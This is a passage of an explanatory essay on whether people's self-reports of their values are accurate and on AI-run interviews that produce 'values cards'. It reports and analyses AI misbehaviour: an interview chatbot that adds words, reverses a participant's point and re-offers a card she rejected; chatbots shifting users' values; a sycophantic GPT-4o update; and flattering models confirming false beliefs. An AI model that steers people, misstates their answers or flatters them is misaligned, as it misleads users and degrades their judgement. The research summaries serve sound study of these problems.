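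The job applicant study has a similar weakness, because its correlations compare group averages for only five details. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and half like her less. The average effect could be zero, and a reader who correctly reported a large effect would seem to be mistaken. Other psychologists reanalysed the data and concluded that readers had some access to their own thinking. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

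Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several other problems. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also didn't test whether people could report more accurately if told in advance to watch how they were choosing.

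*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and then blame introspection for missing the causes. A shopper could know that she was comparing the knit of the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed best.

The distinction helps, but she would still be wrong to say that the knit explained her choice, because all four pairs had the same knit. How much this matters depends on what somebody does with her answer. An assistant that used it to buy her finely knitted stockings might well please her, because in most shops the pairs do differ. The assistant would go wrong if it used her answer to predict which of four identical pairs she would pick.

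In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon offered a more general account of when people's reports are accurate. Roughly, people can report the thoughts they are attending to, best by saying them aloud as they work on a task, and can still report much of this shortly afterwards. Their reports become less reliable when a researcher asks for reasons or general rules, because people then have to infer things they may never have thought about. On this account, the shoppers could have described what they were examining, but when asked about position, they were being asked for a cause they had never noticed.

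The interview for a values card includes both kinds of question. Asking Maya what she noticed when her friend talked about the new kitchen is fairly close to what Ericsson and Simon recommend, except that the call was months ago. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was there and fill the gaps with what is plausible. Asking what she generally pays attention to on a good call is worse, because she has to summarise many calls and may describe what a good friend would do.

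### Reasons for a face they hadn't chosen

Choice blindness experiments can show that a particular person's explanation is false, which the studies from the 1970s couldn't do. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 pairs he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one.

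People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of the 354 trials where the faces were switched, or 13%. Counting everything they said later, they noticed at most 26% of the switches. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike, but they did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose.

Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some praised a feature that only the face they hadn't chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Raters who didn't know which trials were switched found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones. But some participants gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as saying she was smiling while they held a picture of a solemn woman. So at least some of the explanations drew on the real choice.

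According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Johansson said that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people saw the switch and were too polite to mention it. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they did want if they had reached it through the wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences.

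In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say is often cited but has not led to a research programme. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral attitudes. People rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper form, and the researchers then used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of some statements while leaving the ratings in place. When asked to discuss their answers, many people didn't notice the change and argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

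This is more worrying for values cards than the faces are. Few people have a lasting reason to prefer one stranger's photograph to another, but they might be expected to know their own moral opinions. If Maya's interviewer misread an answer and repeated the misread version to her, she might sincerely explain why she held a view she had never expressed.

The experiments that secretly switch photographs show that people can explain a choice they didn't make, but not that they invent their reasons when nobody has switched anything. Someone handed the wrong photograph has to answer with misleading evidence in front of them, and most people reasonably trust that the photograph in their hand is the one they pointed at.

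### Comparing reports with choices

Researchers can check people's reports without tricking them. Participants make many choices, and researchers estimate from those choices how much each feature mattered, then compare the results with the participants' own estimates.

Suppose Maya chooses between cafés that differ only in whether they are quiet and whether they are near. When two are equally near, she picks the quiet one 88 times out of 100. When two are equally quiet, she picks the near one 73 times out of 100. The odds formula used for her viewing log gives quiet a weight of ln(88/12), or about 2, and nearness a weight of ln(73/27), or about 1. Dividing both weights by the larger gives 1 for quiet and 0.5 for nearness. Maya then reports how much each feature mattered to her, and her sister, who has seen all the choices, guesses how much each mattered to Maya.

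| | Quiet | Nearness | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from Maya's choices | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
| Maya's report | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Her sister's guess | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Maya is close, and closer than her sister, so she also meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, which needs more than two features because two points always lie on a straight line. With only two, the correlation could only be 1 or −1, however good or bad the report.

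In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), Americans recruited online each made 100 choices between options described by nine features. They chose either between imaginary homes to rent or between real films, and those choosing films knew they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The average correlation between the weights people said they gave the features and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

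About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, such as size, and could score a perfect 1 by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Earlier studies assumed that everyone adds up all the features in proportion to their weights. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants chose that way, so the older studies probably underestimated how self-aware people were.

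Morris and colleagues then paid other people to work out someone's weights from that person's choices. These observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the original participants weren't paid to report accurately. If people merely inferred their weights from their own choices or from common beliefs about renting a home, the observers would have done as well as they did. People might still have drawn on memories of earlier choices, which the observers lacked. Morris and colleagues doubt this, because people with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate.

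Where the accuracy comes from hardly matters for a card, as long as Maya knows something her log doesn't show. Otherwise, the assistant could read the log and skip the interview.

The result surprised specialists. The 147 decision scientists who predicted the correlation for homes expected 0.44 on average, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, instead found little evidence that people know what guides their choices. In the study, 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features, then ranked the features. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the feature that had mattered most in their choices. Random guessing would give 11.1%, and the difference could easily be chance. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine features matters to someone. Morris and colleagues settled on 100 after running simulations.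 If Farber's estimates were too noisy, people would have seemed not to know what guided their choices even if they had ranked the features correctly.

The results on homes and films are the best evidence for self-report, but values cards are a harder test of it. Morris and colleagues listed the nine features in a table and later asked participants about those same nine. Maya has no table with a row for "subjects my friend has avoided", so she has to find the criteria herself. Participants did first describe their choices in their own words, which is more like an interview, but the published analysis omits those descriptions. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

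Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they can have reasons not to know or not to say what influenced them. Most of the choices that interest designers of values cards are social. Individuals' accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict who would be accurate. So an interviewer can't identify the reliable people by asking how well they know themselves.

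### Four things Maya might be reporting

Part of the dispute comes from treating every answer to "why?" as the same kind of report. Suppose Maya asked her friend about her husband after the friend had talked for a long time without mentioning him. She might report any of the following:

| Subject of the report | What Maya might say | Evidence that she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where her attention went | "I noticed that she hadn't mentioned him." | She was reading her email at that point in the call |
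| What caused her choice | "That's why I asked." | She asks after him on every call, whatever her friend mentions |
| What justified it | "Good friends ask." | A convincing reason to leave the subject alone |
| What she wishes to attend to | "I want to listen for things like that." | On reflection, she doesn't want to |

She could be right about one of these and wrong about another. She may have noticed the silence about the husband but asked only because she always does. She may also have a good justification that she did not think of during the call.

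The stocking study and the comparison of reported with estimated weights both concern causes. Choice blindness shows mainly that people can justify a choice they didn't make. None of these experiments measured what people paid attention to, and Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows what she is attending to at any moment. They add that this knowledge can mislead her, because something that caught her attention may have had no effect on her choice.

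A values card requires an accurate report of attention and a modest claim about causes, because an attentional policy has to be a *criterion* in the choice. If Maya notices every pause but would say exactly the same things without them, the pauses aren't a criterion for her. She doesn't have to know everything else that affected her choice, so the card can be accurate even if she is also more likely to ask when her phone is on the right-hand side of the table.

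The word "constitutive" adds the judgement that attending to the pauses is part of living well. No brain scan or record of Maya's gaze could show that this judgement is mistaken, though she may change her mind.

An interviewer could easily fill a values card with justifications and wishes. "PAUSES where she seems to be deciding whether to go on" reads the same whether Maya listens for them or only thinks she should. A wish is still worth recording, because an assistant could help Maya become the listener she wants to be. But if the assistant treated the wish as a habit, it might leave her to notice the pauses on her own, when a reminder before the call would be more useful.

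### Do people have to live by a value to describe it?

Klingefjord and colleagues expect the cards to describe real habits because they think people get to know a value's path of attention only by regularly acting on it.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong, as the interview's question about role models already suggested. A daughter can describe what her mother, a nurse, looks for in a patient's face, and a novelist who has never swindled anyone can describe what a con man pays attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues also say that participants in the 2023 trial could evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through it. The two claims don't flatly contradict each other, because recognising a good description is easier than producing one, but together they leave less room for experience to make a difference.

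Experience isn't always enough, either. Nisbett and Wilson repeat the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people can do skilled things without being able to describe how. Maya's aunt, who always seems to know when something is wrong, might say only "I just listen." An articulate niece who is a poor listener could produce a better card.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Practice should help most with details that an outsider wouldn't think to invent, for example that this friend goes quiet when she is upset but also when she is stirring soup. Researchers could find out by asking hospice nurses, and people who have never sat with a dying patient, to write cards for doing so. Other nurses would then try to tell which cards came from colleagues. If they couldn't, a convincing card would be no evidence that its author lived by it. (Cards that a language model writes raise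 the same doubt, and the next section returns to them.)

### A test that would settle it

Klingefjord and colleagues didn't check whether the cards in their trial predicted anything people later did, which is what the dispute is about.

A test could recruit 200 people who often phone a close friend. Each would do the interview, fill in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and complete a one-page form rating things like how closely they listen for pauses. Without the form, better predictions from the cards than from the questionnaire might only show that questions about phone calls predict behaviour on phone calls better than questions about life in general.

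A month later, participants would listen to recordings of people talking about their week. At several points they would choose between two replies, such as a gentle question about a subject the speaker has dropped and a cheerful remark about the speaker's new kitchen. Researchers who had never met the participants would predict each choice using only the card, only the questionnaire or only the form. They would also predict the choices from another participant's card.

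The borrowed card matters because a well-written card may be a good guide to how most people listen. Suppose the predictions came out like this:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct, if Maya's report adds little | Correct, if it adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| The more popular reply | 65% | 65% |
| Schwartz's questionnaire | 66% | 66% |
| One-page form | 68% | 68% |
| Another participant's card | 70% | 70% |
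| The person's own card | 71% | 79% |

In both columns the person's own card beats the questionnaire. But in the middle column a stranger's card does almost as well, so nearly all of the improvement comes from having a good description of listening rather than from what this person told the interviewer. The last column is the only one where people report something about themselves that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

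Researchers could measure attention more directly by covering each line of a written message until the reader clicks on it, and recording which lines she opens and for how long. Eye-tracking interferes less with reading, but people may look at an option because they have already decided on it, a possibility that *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* examines in recordings of people choosing snacks. The researchers would therefore also need to remove a cue, such as the friend's silence about her husband, and see whether the reply changes.

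Testing the card against Maya's choices and against her attention might give different results. If it predicted what she noticed but not how she replied, the assistant could still use it to find her a quiet half-hour for the call, but shouldn't draft her messages from it. If it predicted neither, the assistant should treat it as a description of the friend Maya would like to be, and ask whether she wants help becoming that friend.

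## How far the interview produces the answer

Even if Maya knows what she listens for on a call, her card may not record it, because a chatbot chooses the questions, sums up her answers and drafts the text that she approves. Any of these steps could add something to the card that she wouldn't have said herself. The full interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published for the *Religious Adherence* card shows how this can happen.

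### One interview, turn by turn

The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider when a Christian girl wants advice about an abortion. The participant answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have one. She wrote that life is sacred, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion is murder. A language model later rated this the most ideological opening message about the abortion question.

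The chatbot asked for a decision she had made based on these values, and she replied with the commandment not to kill. When it asked again, she described a time she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian, but she was in college and more concerned about herself, so she would have had an abortion.

Her story was about a time she didn't live by the value. The chatbot responded that she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", which she hadn't said. It asked what she pays attention to when she looks back, and she said that she had matured in her faith, was no longer pro-choice, and now thinks of how others would feel. At the time she had been scared and worried, and she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions.

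In its next summary, the chatbot reversed that last point and told her that she reflects on the full outcomes of her actions when she makes decisions. She didn't correct it, and said that these things would help if she remembered to look to the Bible. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, almost in the chatbot's own words.

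It then showed her a card under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists four policies: situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

The participant wrote "Yes exactly", but not for users of other religions. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide everyone's conversations and asked whether she was satisfied with it as it stood. She said no. When it asked again about only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she agreed, but still only for fellow Christians.

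The reassurance probably hadn't convinced her, because her condition makes little sense if the card applied only to her own conversations. The reassurance also seems to have been wrong.

The card keeps her view that faith should guide decisions. It leaves out Jesus, the Bible, the commandment, the unborn child and the feelings of others, and it adds "loyalty" and "blessing", which had not come up in the conversation. She had said what God forbids, which she thinks is true for everyone, but under the card ChatGPT should support whatever the user believes. It could therefore help a user whose church permits abortion to choose one. Adding the word "Christian" would have dealt with her stated objection, but the chatbot never offered to add it.

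This is one interview, and a 2023 model conducted it. The participant also objected twice, so she wasn't someone who would agree to anything.

### How an interviewer can shape an answer

*SparkMe* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer, calls a question leading if it "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response". By this standard, "torn" was new content, and the question about confidence suggested a feeling for her to confirm. "What happens when you consult the Bible?" would not have been leading. The standard is so strict that most of what the chatbot wrote fails it, including its praise for her faith journey, but anyone with a transcript can apply it.

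A summary of the interview can also change the answer. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI-written summaries may omit, reorganise or alter details, and advises researchers to have them checked. The person who gave the answers is the obvious one to do this, but the choice blindness experiments suggest that she may not notice a mistake and may even defend it. Of the 66 people who reported on their interviews for the 2026 study, 19 also said the questions weren't sensitive enough to their answers.

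People also agree out of politeness or to finish the interview. The chatbot kept asking the participant whether she was satisfied, and the interview ended when she gave a qualified yes. She was doing paid work, and another objection would have made the interview longer.

The stories that participants judged after their interviews are another source of influence, because each showed someone changing their mind in the direction GPT-4 proposed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested something similar in conversations about eating habits. People changed their attitudes more when a second AI agent was persuaded than when it resisted, but not significantly more than when there was no second agent. Seeing someone persuaded may therefore add little to the argument itself. Seeing someone resist seems to weaken the argument, and no character in the trial's stories did so.

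### The same description for 39 students

A language model told only that a woman was a Christian who opposed abortion could probably have written *Religious Adherence* without interviewing her. She might well have accepted that card too. Psychologists have long known that people readily accept descriptions that weren't written for them.

For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," and Forer had taken most of them from an astrology book.

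Students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of about 4.3. They then marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average.

The students had some reason to accept the statement, since most people are critical of themselves. But because it is true of nearly everyone, it barely distinguishes one person from another. Forer argues that confirming such statements is useless because it can't show that the test measured anything. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

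The students were more discerning about individual statements. Thirty-eight agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. An interviewer could therefore ask Maya about each line of her card separately instead of asking whether the whole card represents her.

Values cards are usually more specific than an astrology book, and people can edit them. Not everybody listens for "SUBJECTS she would normally mention and has left out", but most people may like to think they would, and they might accept the description for that reason.

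### How much can a chatbot change what people say?

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the study closest to a values interview. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and hadn't named any values. The control group read AI-written considerations but couldn't reply to them. Everyone filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire before this, just after it, and again after advising on another dilemma without AI.

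The conversations shifted people's answers towards self-interested values, mainly achievement and power, and away from values like caring and tradition. Relative to the control group, the shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and it was close to zero by the end of the next task. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their answers shifted, so asking Maya whether the interviewer seemed neutral wouldn't show whether it had influenced her.

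Even a shift that fades within the hour could matter, because a values interview produces its card straight after the conversation, when the shift is likely to be largest, and an assistant might then use the card for years. However, the participants were discussing strangers' problems, and Maya's views about her own friend may be harder to shift.

Opinions can also move without anyone intending it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had not been instructed to persuade them. The shift was about one point on a scale from −5 to 5 in the condition with the largest effect.

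The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes British experiments in which a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. These figures show how persuasive a conversation can be, but they don't measure the effect of a values interview, in which the interviewer shouldn't be trying to persuade anyone.

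A change in what people say may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and the combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. An interview could therefore change Maya's card without changing how she listens to her friend.

### What acceptance is worth

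In the 2023 trial, 95% of participants said that a merged card represented them well. To judge accuracy from this figure, we need to know how often people would accept a foil card, which is a card that didn't come from their interview, shown to test whether they reject it.

Suppose that before Maya sees her card, we think it equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate. Let a be the chance that she accepts an accurate card and f the chance that she accepts an inaccurate one. If she accepts, the probability that the card is accurate is

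a/(a + f).

We can set a to the trial's 95%, assuming people accept accurate cards at that rate, and f to the foil acceptance rate. The trial didn't use foils, so the rates in the first column below are invented.

| Foil cards accepted (invented) | Chance the card is accurate if she accepts it | Chance the card is accurate if she rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 53% | 25% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

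If people accept 85% of foils, Maya's approval is very weak evidence, raising the probability only from 50% to 53%. If they accept only 30%, her approval is fairly good evidence, though about one accepted card in four would still be inaccurate. A rejection is more informative than an acceptance in both cases, because people who accept most cards must have some reason to reject one. Interviewers should therefore take a "no" like the *Religious Adherence* participant's very seriously.

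The foils have to be plausible. Nearly everyone would reject a card about humiliating one's friends, which would make the real cards look better than they are. But a plausible foil might also be true of the person. Maya may care about making her friend laugh even if she never mentioned it. Researchers could ask her to choose between the two cards, or to say which lines she would act on if she could keep only four.

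*AI and My Values* describes something close to a foil test. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, then rated answers that an AI had written on their behalf and answers from a persona designed to be their opposite. They didn't know which was which, and some rated both highly. Thirteen of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

### Clarification or steering?

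On this argument, any influence from the interviewer counts as an error. Charles Taylor would reject that, because he holds that a value often starts out vague and is partly shaped by being put into words. If Maya had only a dim sense of what made some calls good, the interviewer had no fully formed value to record. She could come out of the interview valuing her friend's silences more clearly than before, which is what a good conversation should help her do. But Taylor also thinks a person can describe what matters to her in a way that distorts it, so he doesn't accept every wording.

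Survey researchers have a more practical defence. According to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a flexible conversation lets people check and correct an interviewer's understanding on the spot, which a fixed questionnaire doesn't. It cites research in which this improved answers about income and other topics without significant interviewer effects. Income is an easier case than friendship, though, because a payslip can show whether the conversation helped, and there is no similar record to check Maya's answer against.

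If change can be legitimate, we need some way of separating it from the pressure and manipulation that Edelman and colleagues warn about. Several kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | Suggests clarification | Suggests steering |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Maya can connect it to a call she remembers | The chatbot offered it and she agreed |
| Her objections | They change the card | The chatbot explains them away |
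| A different interviewer | Arrives at a similar card | Arrives at an unrelated one |
| Changes in many people | They move in different directions | They all move the same way |
| Learning how the card came about | She still wants it | She feels misled |

The transcript looks bad on the first two rows, although the participant herself supplied the account of how her faith had changed. The results from Rahman and colleagues look bad on the fourth row, because groups talking to three different chatbots all moved towards achievement and power, whereas people working out their own values should move in various directions.

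None of this evidence is conclusive on its own. A friend may suggest the very word Maya was looking for. Two interviewers may arrive at different cards because she has more than one value. Even a card she still accepts after a month could result from steering, given how long some of the persuasion in the British experiments lasted.

### Could the card replace the value?

An accurate card may also change Maya after the interview. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes two of a relative's friends, who wore step counters on a European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

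Value capture happens when someone with rich, subtle or still-forming values meets an explicit, usually simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it. She may have agreed to this. Nguyen thinks the main harm is that her values no longer fit her circumstances. People normally try out a value, notice whether it leaves them absorbed or miserable, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he was miserable aiming for ever harder climbs, but happy once he looked for elegant ones instead.

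A card seems much safer than a step counter because it has no score, its wording is supposed to come from Maya, and she can edit it. Nguyen also excludes cases where people adapt a value they got from someone else. For example, a friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and he came to love it in his own way. He excludes using a simple target as a stand-in too, if the person keeps checking it against what she cares about.

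The risk increases once an assistant starts using the card. Suppose that after each call, Maya's assistant reports how many pauses she left and whether her friend brought up anything difficult. Maya would still say she values the friendship. But she might start to judge a call by whether her friend confided in her, and count an hour of laughing about nothing as a failure. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the person describes her value as before but applies it according to an outside measure.

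Merging cards also makes value capture more likely, since Maya may receive a card that came from a stranger's interview. The way the chatbot asks for approval has the same effect. Nguyen compares captured values to a software licence, which a user can only accept or refuse as a whole. The *Religious Adherence* participant was in a similar position when she asked for a change and the chatbot offered her the same card again.

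No study of values cards appears to have tested whether they have this effect. Maya can reduce the risk by treating the card as a note she wrote on a particular day. The assistant could ask every few months whether she still wants the card, invite her to add a line about laughing, and avoid turning it into a score.

### An experiment with foils, different interviewers and a retest

An experiment could show how much of a values card comes from the person and how much from the interviewer. Researchers would recruit several hundred people and randomly assign each to a trained human interviewer, one of two chatbots built on different language models, or a fixed list of questions with no follow-up. Every interview would cover the same kind of choice, such as how to spend a call with a close friend.

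After the interview, each participant would see three cards in random order. One would come from their own answers and another from a stranger's interview on the same subject. A language model would write the third from the participant's age, sex and occupation alone. All three would have the same length and style. The participant would rate each line and then choose the card they would want an assistant to follow.

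Four to six weeks later, everyone would have another interview with a different interviewer and rate the original three cards again. The researchers should compare the new ratings with the recorded originals, not with what people recall, because people can misremember their ratings. Three weeks after revealing his trick, Forer asked his students to recall how they had rated the sketch, and half of the 16 who had given it a 5 remembered a lower rating.

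Judges who didn't know who had written what would then try to match each person's second card with the first, choosing from four cards by different people, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. If they succeeded 80% of the time, most of the content would be coming from the person, whichever interviewer they had. If they did little better than chance but could easily tell which interviewer had produced a card, the interviewers would be writing the answers. How often people accepted foils would show whether they could tell the difference themselves.

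As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines foil cards, randomly assigned interviewers and a later retest. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) still lists model biases and interviewer effects among the field's open questions. Researchers have tried parts of this design. *AInterviewer* (2026) randomly assigned 40 people to a human or an AI interviewer, but compared the quality of their answers, not whether the two groups reported different things. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly matched people with a human or an AI as they arrived, without telling them which, so random assignment is practical even with live human interviewers.

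## Whether answers given at the time match later judgement

Even if Maya talks to a second interviewer a month later and produces the same card, her assistant still has to find out whether she is glad of how it uses the card. It could watch which suggestions she takes, or ask for a thumbs-up right after each one. Companies that run feeds and chatbots have done both with millions of users. They and outside researchers have begun to compare the results with what people say they want and with what they say afterwards.

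### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter (now X), which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, gave users the tweets they said they wanted.

In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking, so comparing the two sets showed what the algorithm added. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

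Readers rated the algorithm's tweets higher overall by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower by 0.18. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed bell-shaped curves, a political tweet from the chronological set would be rated above one from the algorithm's set about 55% of the time. The difference in anger was much larger, and on the same assumption the algorithm's political tweet would be the angrier of the two about 70% of the time. The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

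Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. But users' answers put the algorithm only 0.06 ahead. That is a poor result for a system built to personalise, because the chronological feed does not select tweets for quality.

Milli and colleagues then used participants' answers to build a third feed. For each participant, they scored about 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It was also less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A feed that gives people what they ask for might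 therefore show them fewer people they disagree with.

When a participant had given several tweets the same score, the researchers also tried breaking the tie by choosing tweets without hostility towards political opponents, instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed had much less hostility and didn't favour the reader's own side more than the other feeds did. The tweets chosen this way scored just as highly on participants' own answers, but the preference for civility came from the researchers. There were only 20 tweets to choose from, so we can't tell from this what would happen on a platform that could look for polite posts from the other side.

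The study compares participants' behaviour with considered ratings they gave with the tweets in front of them. Nobody asked them again later, so the study doesn't measure whether those ratings match their later judgement.

### The GPT-4o update that its testers liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

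OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others used in training. This and other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

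Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

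OpenAI released several changes at once and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it realised its mistake. The episode shows that a model can get favourable ratings in a small test despite a serious fault, but it doesn't show that the users who gave those ratings later changed their minds.

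### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a live experiment to isolate the effect of agreement. In it, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own life with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

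People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. People in both groups mentioned the model's objectivity about equally often, so those who talked to the agreeable version apparently didn't notice that it was biased in their favour.

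In another experiment, 804 people read about a stranger's conflict and imagined themselves in it. The differences were larger: 2.04 points for being in the right and 1.45 for willingness to repair. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, covering three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

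The live study compared the agreeable version with a critical one rather than a neutral one. Part of the difference may come from the critical version, which could have made people feel guilty and annoyed them into giving it low marks. A third group that talked to a balanced model would have helped show how much. The agreeable version is more realistic, since Cheng and colleagues checked that commercial models endorse users' actions about as often as it did.

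If Maya had quarrelled with her friend, a thumbs-up for the assistant's advice could mean that the advice was good or that it took her side. It wouldn't show whether she would regret following it. Participants answered straight after the conversation, and the 2025 paper reports no later check on whether they had apologised or were glad they hadn't, perhaps because they had nothing to apologise for.

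### What Claude's users said afterwards

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of regret in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. They focused on conversations that could weaken users' judgement by leading them to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values.

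Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations for different kinds of risk, using a sample of 1.5 million from one week of December 2025. Each kind of risk was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent them unchanged.

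Signs that the harm had happened were much rarer. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed that someone had acted against their own values, and about 720 (0.048%) showed that someone had adopted a false belief. The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to tell it.

Some of those who did go back had sent messages that Claude drafted. According to machine-written summaries, they made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The quotations are illustrative rather than exact, to protect privacy.) Maya could feel the same about a message the assistant had written to her friend, even if it had followed her card closely.

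Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where someone had adopted a false belief, but well below average where there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own.

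The study shows that users can rate a conversation highly even when it poses a risk to their judgement, and that some people who acted on the advice regretted it. It doesn't show that people enjoy such conversations and then regret them, because the ratings don't follow one person from an early thumbs-up to a later thumbs-down. Expressions of regret were also among the signs that the classifier looked for, so low ratings in those conversations are close to guaranteed.

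The result for false beliefs is more troubling for relying on later judgement. Most users whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed never expressed regret and kept believing them, sometimes after ending a relationship or losing money as a result. They might well have still approved of the advice a month later.

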